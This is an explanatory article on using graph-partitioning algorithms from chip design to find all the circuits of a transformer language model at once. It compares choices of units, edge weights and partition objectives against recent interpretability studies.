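# Graph partitioning for whole-model circuit discovery

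## What are circuits, and what would it mean to find all of them?

A neural network computes its output with a very large number of small parts. Circuit discovery is the search for groups of these parts that carry out particular pieces of the computation, such as the few neurons that make a language model more likely to predict a word like "essential" after "an". Researchers have mostly looked for one such group at a time. Graph partitioning algorithms split a network of nodes and connections into blocks with few connections between them, and chip designers have long used them to divide electronic circuits with millions of components. If the circuits of a language model are also groups with few connections between them, a partitioning algorithm might find all of them in one run.

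### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives a probability to every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stack in a way that many circuit researchers have since adopted. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The attention heads in a layer work in parallel and move information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. The other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), contains neurons, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron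 takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its result back to the stream.

Since the stream is only a sum, a late layer has access to what an early layer wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues describe this direct link with "virtual weights", the product of the early layer's output weights and the late layer's input weights. The model can thus be treated as a directed graph, with edges from each node to the later nodes that can read its output. The nodes are heads, neurons or whole MLP layers, depending on the detail one wants, and a unit is whichever component serves as a node. The size of the graph depends heavily on this choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses neuron-level graphs of 229,376 to 350,208 nodes, roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many as the same kind of graph has when the nodes are larger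 components.

### One small circuit

The current meaning of "circuit" comes from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (the properties of the input that the network detects) and the weighted edges between them. A similar working definition is used for language models, where a circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out an identifiable part of the computation.

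*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with probability 0.75. In English, the word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound, so some part of the model must make it predict such a word. Finding that part requires a way to score units and a way to check the scores.

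Attribution provides the scores. For a neuron with activation h, when the model's favourite next token is ŷ, Shilov and colleagues compute

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |.

The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much that log-probability would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming the effect is linear. One forward pass and one backward pass give the score of every neuron, so attribution takes little enough compute to use on millions of prompts.

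Researchers can check this by ablation. They overwrite a unit's activation, here with zero (other replacements are possible), and compare the model's new predictions with the old. Shilov and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Their method had picked out six neurons in six different layers. On a sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating those six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. In the example above, ablating the six changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". The researchers also did the reverse, ablating all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except the six and four others that score highly on a large share of all text. The median divergence was then only 0.053.

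This result is strong but limited, because the attention heads and the other layers kept working. The six neurons account for what the MLPs of those six layers contribute, and the rest of the prediction remains unexplained. When only the six and their four companions were left in those layers, removing any one of the six hardly changed the predictions on a further sample of prompts, because the others made up for it. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time might therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

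### The usual procedure

Most circuit research starts with a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure that earlier researchers had followed by hand. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and a metric for how well the model performs it. They then choose the units, which determines the graph. Finally, they run a long series of ablations to remove every connection that the behaviour doesn't need.

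Their example concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17, such as "18" or "19". The dataset consists of sentences of this form. The metric is the probability the model gives to endings above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest. The ablations replace activations with those the model produces on a corrupted dataset of similar sentences, in which the first year gives no reason to prefer some endings over others.

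Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, runs the model and compares the result with the full model's predictions. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

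Each of those tests requires another run of the model. With n prompts and k components, the number of runs grows as n times k, whereas for a gradient estimate it grows only with n, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Gradient estimates have therefore replaced the exhaustive tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate successor, EAP-IG, is the state of the art among methods of this family, according to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). The original scores were rough estimates, and in a small model that completes Python documentation they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the edges' true effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, Syed and colleagues recovered the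 hand-found circuits better overall with these scores than with ACDC, so attribution scores can help locate a circuit even when they estimate the effects of its edges poorly.

### Why the results do not add up to a map

Faster searches make it possible to run many of them. Ten thousand runs would produce ten thousand subgraphs, each tied to its own prompts and metric, and there are several reasons to doubt that together they would explain the model.

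The most obvious limit of studying one task at a time is that somebody has to name the behaviours first. There is no complete list of what a language model does, and a map would be most useful for the behaviours nobody has thought of. Conmy and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had explained some small models on every input in their training distribution, but that doing so for language models was "currently intractable", so work has focused on single tasks. The metric narrows the search further. For example, ACDC tended to miss heads that work against the behaviour being studied, because removing them doesn't worsen the score.

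The circuit found for a behaviour can depend on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of each of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They measured faithfulness, which is how closely a model restricted to the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. On their scale, 1 means full recovery and 0 means no better than a model with every component ablated. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other. In another 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a given box contains. A circuit found from questions about the first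 object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A highly faithful circuit can still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and the box questions in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than that of circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The search had joined two mechanisms, which was not apparent from the combined circuit's score.

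Three methods partly remedy this. Rai and colleagues sort the prompts by their attribution patterns before they look for circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* starts with a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and keeps the components that recur in a set share of them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the MLPs with trained substitutes whose units are easier to interpret. The weights of the connections into those units then stay the same from one input to the next, which would be useful for a map because a graph whose edges change with every prompt is hard to treat as one object. But all three methods start from chosen tasks or behaviours, and we can't tell from one search how its circuit relates to those found by other searches.

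In global circuit discovery, researchers would instead find the circuits of the whole model, across all its inputs, before working out what each one does. A complete result would also show which circuits feed into which, and would leave no large part of the computation unassigned. Shilov and colleagues have come closest. The six neurons above came from their search over ten million prompts, mostly general text. They linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts, then used Leiden, an algorithm for finding communities in networks, to sort them into thousands of groups. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Researchers can therefore search a model of this size without naming behaviours first, but the first results are far from a complete account of its circuits.

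### Borrowing from chip design

Chip designers face a similar problem. A netlist, which lists a chip's components and the wires that join them, can run to millions of entries, too many to lay out in one piece. Designers divide it into blocks with few wires between them, which breaks the work into smaller jobs and helps keep the wires short. *Recent Advances in Graph Partitioning* (Buluç, Meyerhenke and colleagues, 2013) gives the general form of the task, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into k blocks, with each node in exactly one block, so that no block exceeds the average size by more than a fraction ε and the total weight of the edges between blocks, called the cut, is as small as possible. Without the size limit, the way to get the smallest cut is often to separate a few poorly connected nodes and leave everything else together.

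The same algorithm will divide a language model if we treat its units as components and the connections between them as wires. Nobody has to name a behaviour first, and a single run covers every unit. Each block of the partition is a candidate circuit that researchers can test by ablation.

Finding the best partition is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe none exists. The question, known as P versus NP, was still open in November 2026 after many AI proofs in other areas of mathematics, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026). People therefore use heuristics, methods that tend to give good solutions without a guarantee. Some slower algorithms guarantee that their cut is at most some multiple of the minimum, called the approximation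 factor. A factor of two means at most twice the minimum.

The analogy with chips holds only if a language model's circuits interact weakly with one another, so that most of the connection weight lies inside circuits and little of it between them. Chips tend to meet the corresponding condition because engineers assemble them from modules. Training instead adjusts a language model's weights together to improve its predictions, whether or not the resulting model can be divided into weakly interacting parts.

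A transformer's architecture allows its components to operate separately but does not require it. Elhage and colleagues observe that an attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so two heads can write to different parts of it and never affect each other. They also note that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these must communicate with about as many neurons above, so many signals have to share the same space. Finding small circuits does not prove that a model separates into weakly connected parts either. Six neurons may be enough to predict "an" and still have strong connections to thousands of units outside the group. Ablation on "an" prompts shows which units that behaviour needs, but not how strongly they connect to the rest of the model.

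Even if the assumption mostly holds, a block may not correspond to a circuit, because blocks are disjoint by definition while circuits for different behaviours may share units. In the joint circuit for the mixture of addition and box questions, 28% of the edges also appeared in both of the circuits that Rai and colleagues had found for the separate tasks. A partition has to assign each unit at the ends of those edges to a single block, so a block may contain a whole circuit, part of one, or units that several circuits share.

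## What graph should stand for the whole model?

A partitioning algorithm works only with the nodes, connections and weights it is given. Chip designers get these from the netlist. For a language model, researchers have to choose what the nodes are and how to measure the connections between them, and a poor choice will make even a perfect partition useless.

### Choosing the units

The smallest graphs use attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes. Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, has 234 of these components and 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A graph this small is easy to partition, but each node does many unrelated things on different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. Partitioning would therefore put everything an MLP layer does in the same block.

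Single neurons do less, but many of them still respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers often try to undo this by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x from inside the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

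f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards it for doing so with few active features, which often turn out to match concepts that people recognise. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of neurons in the graph.

The resulting graph describes an approximation of the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When features replaced the small model's MLPs, its top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers add whatever the features miss as "error nodes", which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. On a request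 for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Features can also be too narrow. Haiku completed each of twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

Neurons avoid these problems, and they may need less improvement than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked and replaced the rest with their average activations. On 40 new pairs, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for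 the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller or more faithful than those made of neurons.

Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because the alternative was the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Those coordinates have no special role in the computation, whereas each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates. The remaining gap between neurons and features closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP as the attribution method. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps and took ten backward passes. RelP takes one backward pass and treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current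 prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues had viewed neurons less favourably, since neurons scored well below transcoder features on automated tests of interpretability. They tested neurons by setting all activations below a threshold to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the full tracing method on ordinary neurons. The two groups also measured different things. A unit that is hard to describe can still belong to a small, faithful circuit, and for partitioning, the circuit's size and faithfulness matter more than how easily each unit can be described. Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice, although subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour and may not represent the rest of what a model does.

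A graph of neurons alone leaves out the attention heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two separable things. Its query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier positions it attends to, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them. Most tracing methods hold the attention pattern fixed and follow only what the head copies, which can leave out the key step of a computation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

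The attention pattern is hard to draw as ordinary edges because it depends on units in pairs. Ge and colleagues write the score between two positions as a sum over every pair of features, one from each position, with a fixed coefficient for each pair. A hyperedge, which can join more than two nodes, could connect both features to the head, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added such interactions to graphs of single prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For a whole model, it would be simpler to include each head as a node beside the neurons and accept that a head may have several roles.

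### Virtual weights and interference

In the graph of a single prompt, the same neuron at two token positions usually counts as two nodes. A graph of the whole model needs one node per neuron, and each connection needs a weight that holds across positions and prompts. The model's own parameters provide one. If neuron i adds the vector u_i to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and neuron j takes its input from the stream with the weights r_j, the virtual weight between them is

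V_ij = u_i · r_j.

When the activation of i rises by 1, the input of j rises by V_ij, apart from a rescaling of the stream before each layer. (Llama's neurons have two sets of input weights, so each pair has two virtual weights.) Computing V doesn't require running the model. But V doesn't reflect how often either neuron is active, and it omits signals that travel through attention heads or other neurons.

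A more serious problem is interference. Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, so the dot products between them are 0.31 and −0.81. None is zero, even for two features that never occur in the same text. Similarly, a residual stream that carries more features than it has dimensions will create connections between unrelated units.

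These connections can be large. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features in their 18-layer model. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the harm directly in a one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output token raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight worsens every prediction it affects.

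Removing small weights doesn't solve the problem of interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a small network trained to imitate a computation on 128 features using only 16 dimensions. In the original computation, the features formed eight groups with no connections between them, much like the blocks a partitioner is supposed to find. In the trained network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. A partitioner would be unable to distinguish any interference between groups from a real connection.

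Turner and colleagues instead ranked the weights by how much each one changes the model's output, estimated as a KL divergence. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. However, writing out all the virtual weights had turned a model of 2.9 million parameters into one of about 331 million, so the remaining 30% still came to nearly 100 million connections. Real netlists are sparse, and a partitioner may be unable to split a graph this dense without cutting many connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser with better units, and they doubt that their measure will scale to frontier models.

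### Averaged attribution

A cheaper way to reduce interference is to weight each connection by how much it carries on real text. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution of feature i on feature j as

ERA_ij = E[ 1(a_j > 0) · a_i ] · V_ij,

where a_i and a_j are the activations, E is the average over tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when j is active and 0 otherwise. If the two are never active together, ERA is zero, however large V is. A second version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

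TWERA_ij = ( E[ a_i · a_j ] / E[ a_j ] ) · V_ij.

ERA and TWERA treat rare behaviour very differently. Suppose both features have activation 1 on the same one token in 10,000 and are otherwise inactive, and V is 2. ERA is then 0.0002, while TWERA is 2. With ERA, a partitioner would mostly divide up whatever is common in the sample, and it could cut through a rarely used circuit because the edges there would have very little weight.

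Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of a feature for naming games by TWERA and by V, and many more of the top connections made sense with TWERA. But they found pairs with a tiny V and a high TWERA, so frequent joint activity can make a weak connection look important. Both measures cover only the direct path through the residual stream and leave out attention.

Attribution by gradients can include it. For a prompt x, Arora and colleagues score the connection between two neurons as

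A_ij(x) = h_i(x) · ∂h_j / ∂h_i,

with the derivative taken in RelP's simplified version of the model. They then scale the score by how much j matters for the output. The derivative can follow every route from i to j, or only those that pass through no other MLP layer. Using the second kind, they kept about 10% of the candidate connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and recovered over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. It did better than the first kind and is also the better choice for a partition. If i acts on m and m acts on j, the first kind adds a connection from i to j as well, so the partitioner would pay more than once for cutting the same path.

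Arora and colleagues computed these scores for a few chosen tasks. To get a graph of the whole model, one could average them over a broad sample of text. Neuron activations can be negative, so A_ij may be positive on some prompts and negative on others, and a plain average could be near zero for a connection that matters on every prompt. Averaging |A_ij(x)| avoids this. It is uncertain how well such weights predict real effects, but the evidence from features is encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts, and the resulting changes in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

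### Co-occurrence

Researchers can also do without any measure of influence between units and count how often two of them matter on the same prompt. In the graph that Shilov and colleagues built from ten million prompts, a neuron counts as important when it has one of the five highest attribution scores in its layer. If n_ij is the number of prompts on which both i and j are important, the weight is

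z_ij = (n_ij − μ_ij) / σ_ij,

where μ_ij is the count one would expect from how often each neuron is important on its own, and σ_ij is the standard deviation of that count. Two neurons that are each important on a million of the ten million prompts would coincide about 100,000 times by chance. Two that are each important on 1,000 prompts would coincide only 0.1 times, so five joint appearances are already remarkable, with a z-score of about 15. Shilov and colleagues keep a connection if n is at least 5 and z is at least 8.

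These scores are based on each neuron's effect on the model's final prediction, so they include effects that pass through attention. The graph is also fairly easy to build, because it needs only the neuron scores. But its edges have no direction, and two neurons may be important together because they respond to the same word, even if neither affects the other.

It also misses some neurons that contribute at earlier tokens, because Shilov and colleagues compute attribution only at the last token of each prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half of the time.

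### One signal with several readers

Each of these measures gives a weight for every pair of units, but the total weight of the pairs that a partition separates can misstate how much information passes between blocks. Suppose unit u is in block A and three units in block B take its output as input. An ordinary graph has three cut edges, even though u sends the same number to all three units.

Papp, Anegg and Yzelman (2023), in *Partitioning Hypergraphs is Hard*, faced this problem when dividing computations among processors. A value that a thousand steps on another processor need has to travel there only once. Their solution starts from a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which edges have a direction and no path returns to its starting point. For a DAG with nodes V and edges E, let S_u = {v : (u, v) ∈ E} be the direct successors of u. The hyperDAG has the same nodes and one hyperedge for each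 of them,

e_u = {u} ∪ S_u.

If λ_e is the number of blocks that hyperedge e touches, the connectivity metric is

Σ_e (λ_e − 1).

In the example, e_u contains u and its three readers. It touches two blocks, so it adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the total. If one of the readers moved to a third block, e_u would add 2, because the signal would have to reach two other blocks. Chip netlists have much the same form, since one wire often runs from the output of a component to the inputs of several others.

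A transformer has no loops between layers within a forward pass, so it fits the definition. The difficulty is that every later layer can read every earlier output from the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 444,416 neurons in later layers can read the output of a single neuron in the first layer.

If the neurons are divided into two equal blocks that each contain neurons from every layer, every neuron outside the last layer has readers in both blocks, and the total cut is 444,416. The smallest cut comes from putting the first 16 layers in one block and the last 16 in the other. Only the neurons in the first half then have readers in the other block, and the cut falls to 229,376. The partitioner would therefore split the model by layer order, which reveals nothing about circuits.

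The hyperDAG is therefore useful only if it leaves out most of the possible readers. One could include j in the hyperedge of i only when their averaged attribution exceeds a threshold, but the result depends heavily on that threshold. If the threshold is too low, the order of the layers will dominate again, and if it is too high, the graph will lose many weak connections that matter in combination. A hyperedge also has only one weight, whereas i may affect one reader strongly and another hardly at all. The weight could be the largest of these effects or their sum, and the choice would change which hyperedges carry the largest penalty when cut.

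The connectivity metric also fits a transformer less well than it fits a set of processors. It counts a signal once however many units read it, but it doesn't account for signals that add together before any unit reads them. If a thousand neurons in block A feed one neuron in block B, the hyperDAG counts a thousand signals. In the transformer, their outputs first add together in the residual stream, and the receiving neuron takes in a single weighted sum. At any token and layer, block A's neurons together contribute one vector, however many neurons there are. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers. The metric can therefore still greatly overstate how much passes between two blocks.

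### Direction and sign

The connectivity metric ignores direction, since a hyperedge counts the same whichever of its nodes sends the signal. Researchers can record the sender of each hyperedge and restore the directions afterwards. The map of blocks may still be harder to read than the graph of units, because two blocks can send signals to each other even though every signal runs forward through the layers. For example, block A may send a signal to block B in layer 5 and receive one back in layer 10, so neither block comes before the other.

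Whoever builds the graph must decide how to treat negative weights before partitioning it. Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. An opening bracket raises its activation and a closing bracket lowers it, both through the same attention head. This is plainly one mechanism, but if the connection from the closing bracket to the feature has a negative weight, an algorithm that minimises the total weight between blocks can reduce that total by putting them in different blocks. Taking absolute values makes suppression count as a connection, just as excitation does.

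This works only if the negative connection has a weight. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for "can't answer" that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. When the suppression succeeds, the two kinds of feature are not active together, so ERA and TWERA are close to zero and the connection disappears from the graph. The researchers found the connection by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features that were active on only one of the two. This comparison requires someone to suspect the mechanism beforehand, which global circuit discovery is meant to avoid.

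### What belongs in the same block

The choice of connections also determines what kind of group a block will be. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups, including ones for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. A partition based on direct influence would tend to keep the whole chain from Dallas to Austin in one block. A partition based on how similar neurons' roles are might instead make each of the six groups a separate block.

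*ADAG* automates this second kind of grouping. For each neuron it computes two profiles: how much of its activation comes from each input token, and how much it adds to each likely output token. If two neurons have input similarity p and output similarity q, with negative values set to zero, their connection on a prompt is the harmonic mean

2pq / (p + q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 this is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5, so neurons need both similar inputs and similar outputs to be grouped together. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% when k-means, a standard clustering method, used the raw profiles. But the groups were not clearly separated, scoring 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that many neurons are about as close to another group as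 to their own.

Direct influence fits the definition of a circuit better than similarity does, because a computation usually involves steps with different inputs and outputs. But direct influence can miss units that work in parallel. For example, the six neurons for "an" do much the same job and may have little effect on one another, so a graph of direct influence between neurons might not link them, even though co-occurrence links them easily.

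One remedy is to include the input and output tokens as nodes, as researchers already do in graphs of single prompts. The hyperedges of the six neurons would then all contain the same output words, which would make the partitioner more likely to keep the neurons together. But each word would also belong to exactly one block, so a common word could draw thousands of otherwise unrelated neurons towards its block.

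## What should the partition minimise?

A partitioning algorithm searches for the partition with the best score. The formula for that score, called the objective, determines what kind of blocks the algorithm finds.

A small graph shows how much the choice of objective matters. Nodes a to e all have edges to one another, nodes f, g and h form a triangle, and a single edge joins e to f, giving 8 nodes and 14 edges in total. If the nodes were units of a model, most people would see two circuits, a to e and f to h.

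### The cut and the balance constraint

The simplest objective is the edge cut, the total weight of the edges that run between blocks:

cut = Σ w_ij, over all pairs i, j in different blocks.

The natural 5/3 split cuts one edge. Putting all eight nodes in one block cuts none, so minimising the edge cut alone has a trivial solution in any graph. Requiring two non-empty blocks would be enough to recover the natural split here, but not in general. If a ninth node were attached to h by one edge, separating it from the other eight would also cut only one edge, tying with the natural split.

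Partitioners avoid the trivial answer with the balance constraint. For n nodes and k blocks, every block must satisfy

|V_s| ≤ (1 + ε) ⌈n / k⌉,

where the brackets round up. With two blocks and ε = 0, each block of the example must have exactly four nodes. The best such split moves e over to the triangle and cuts four edges. The natural split is allowed only if ε is at least 0.25.

Chip designers have a physical reason to accept this. Each component takes up area, and *Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning with Vertex Weights Revisited* (Maas and Schlag, 2021) states that tightly balanced blocks minimise the total area of the circuit. Placement programs used to assign each block to a region of the chip and then divide it again, until the regions were small enough to arrange directly. *A Direct k-Way Hypergraph Partitioning Algorithm for Optimizing the Steiner Tree Metric* (Heuer, 2023) explains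 that these programs have since fallen out of fashion. Designers want short wires, and minimising the cut, meaning the connections between blocks, shortens them only indirectly.

A language model has no area to fill, and nothing suggests that its circuits are of equal size. Shilov and colleagues found a group of two neurons that suppress the word "fraction", a group of eight that carry out addition and a group of 42 that carry out multiplication. If a partitioner divided the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into 10,000 blocks with ε = 0.03, no block could have more than 47 neurons, so a circuit of 200 neurons would be split across at least five blocks. The average block would have about 46 neurons, so nearly all blocks would be almost full, and a circuit of two neurons would probably share its block with dozens of unrelated ones.

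A much larger ε doesn't solve this by itself, because the constraint only sets a maximum block size and doesn't indicate which sizes are natural. With ε = 10 the limit rises to 506 neurons, which leaves room for the circuit of 200. But the partitioner could then make about 890 full blocks and use the other 9,100 or so blocks for single neurons with weak connections.

### Cutting hyperedges

The cut-net metric is simpler than the connectivity metric. It counts each hyperedge that touches more than one block once, however many blocks it touches.

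In the example, let every edge run from the earlier letter to the later one. Node a then sends a signal to b, c, d and e, so its hyperedge is {a, b, c, d, e}. The hyperedge of e is {e, f}. With two blocks, the metrics are always equal, and the natural split scores 1 on both. With three or more, they can differ. Splitting the graph into {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f, g, h} cuts four hyperedges, so the cut-net metric is 4, but the hyperedges of a and b each touch all three blocks, so the connectivity metric is 6. The connectivity metric is preferable for circuits because, under cut-net, once a neuron's hyperedge is cut, its remaining readers can be scattered over any number of blocks without increasing the score.

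The balance constraint does more damage here than it did with ordinary edges. The best 4/4 split is now {b, c, d, e} and {a, f, g, h}, which cuts only the hyperedges of a and e. Putting e with the triangle instead of a would cut four hyperedges. The partitioner therefore groups a with three nodes it has no connection to, because a sends the same signal to all its readers and separating it from them cuts only one hyperedge.

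### Keeping the order of computation

That split also loses the order of the computation, since a sends a signal to b in the other block and e sends one back to f. Acyclic partitioning forbids this by requiring that the graph of blocks, with an arrow from one block to another wherever a signal crosses, has no loops. *Multilevel Acyclic Hypergraph Partitioning* (Popp, Schlag and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for embedded processors, whose limited memory makes the constraint necessary. One way the method finds a starting partition is to split the hypergraph in two, ignoring the directions, and then repair the result. To remove all signals from the first block to the second, it moves the receiving nodes into the first block, along with everything in the second block that those nodes lead to. Then it restores the balance, using only moves that don't create a new loop. It also tries removing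 the signals from the second block to the first, and keeps the better result.

In the example, removing the signals from {b, c, d, e} to {a, f, g, h} means moving f, g and h into the first block, which leaves only a in the second. To restore the balance, b, c and d have to join a. The result, {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h}, is the only acyclic 4/4 split. It cuts four hyperedges, while the best unrestricted split cut two. The best acyclic partition can never have a smaller cut than the best partition overall, but the difference varies. The natural 5/3 split is already acyclic, so the constraint doesn't increase its cut.

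Requiring an acyclic partition may have serious drawbacks for a language model. Two circuits that span the same layers can easily exchange signals in both directions, and an acyclic partition would have to merge them or divide at least one. The constraint also favours splitting the model by layer order, since such a split always satisfies it. It makes more sense to leave the constraint out and accept loops between blocks.

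### Normalised cut

Instead of limiting the size of blocks, an objective can make it costly to have blocks that are too small or too large. The normalised cut divides what leaves each block by the block's total connections:

Ncut = Σ_s cut(V_s) / vol(V_s).

Here cut(V_s) is the weight of the edges that leave block s, and vol(V_s), its volume, is the sum of its nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is the number or total weight of its edges. In the example, the natural split has blocks of volume 21 and 7, so its normalised cut is 1/21 + 1/7 = 0.19. For the best 4/4 split it is 4/16 + 4/12 = 0.58. Cutting off h alone gives 2/2 + 2/26 = 1.08, because all of h's edges leave its block. Conductance, one of the related measures in the survey by Buluç and colleagues, divides the cut by the smaller of the two volumes.

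Minimising the normalised cut favours blocks whose connections are mostly internal, whatever their size. A block of six neurons and one of 600 score equally well if each has a tenth of its connection weight going outside the block. But putting the whole model in one block still gives a normalised cut of zero, so researchers have to choose the number of blocks without knowing how many circuits a language model has.

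### Modularity and its resolution limit

Modularity needs neither the number of blocks nor their size. It compares the edges inside each block with the number one would expect by chance:

Q = Σ_s [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ],

where L is the number of edges in the graph, l_s the number inside block s, and d_s the volume of the block. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the block if the edges were placed at random and each node kept its degree. The natural split of the example has modularity 13/14 − (21/28)² − (7/28)² = 0.304. The best 4/4 split has 0.204, and a single block has exactly 0.

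The drawback is that the expected number of edges between two blocks depends on the whole graph. Merging blocks with volumes d₁ and d₂ raises Q whenever the number of edges between them exceeds d₁d₂ / 2L. In the example that threshold is 21 × 7 / 28 = 5.25, and there is only one edge, so the blocks stay apart. If the same eight nodes belonged to a larger network with 60 more edges, none of which touched them, L would rise to 74 and the threshold would fall to 0.99. The single edge would then exceed the threshold, so modularity would be higher with all eight nodes in one block, even though the edges among them are the same.

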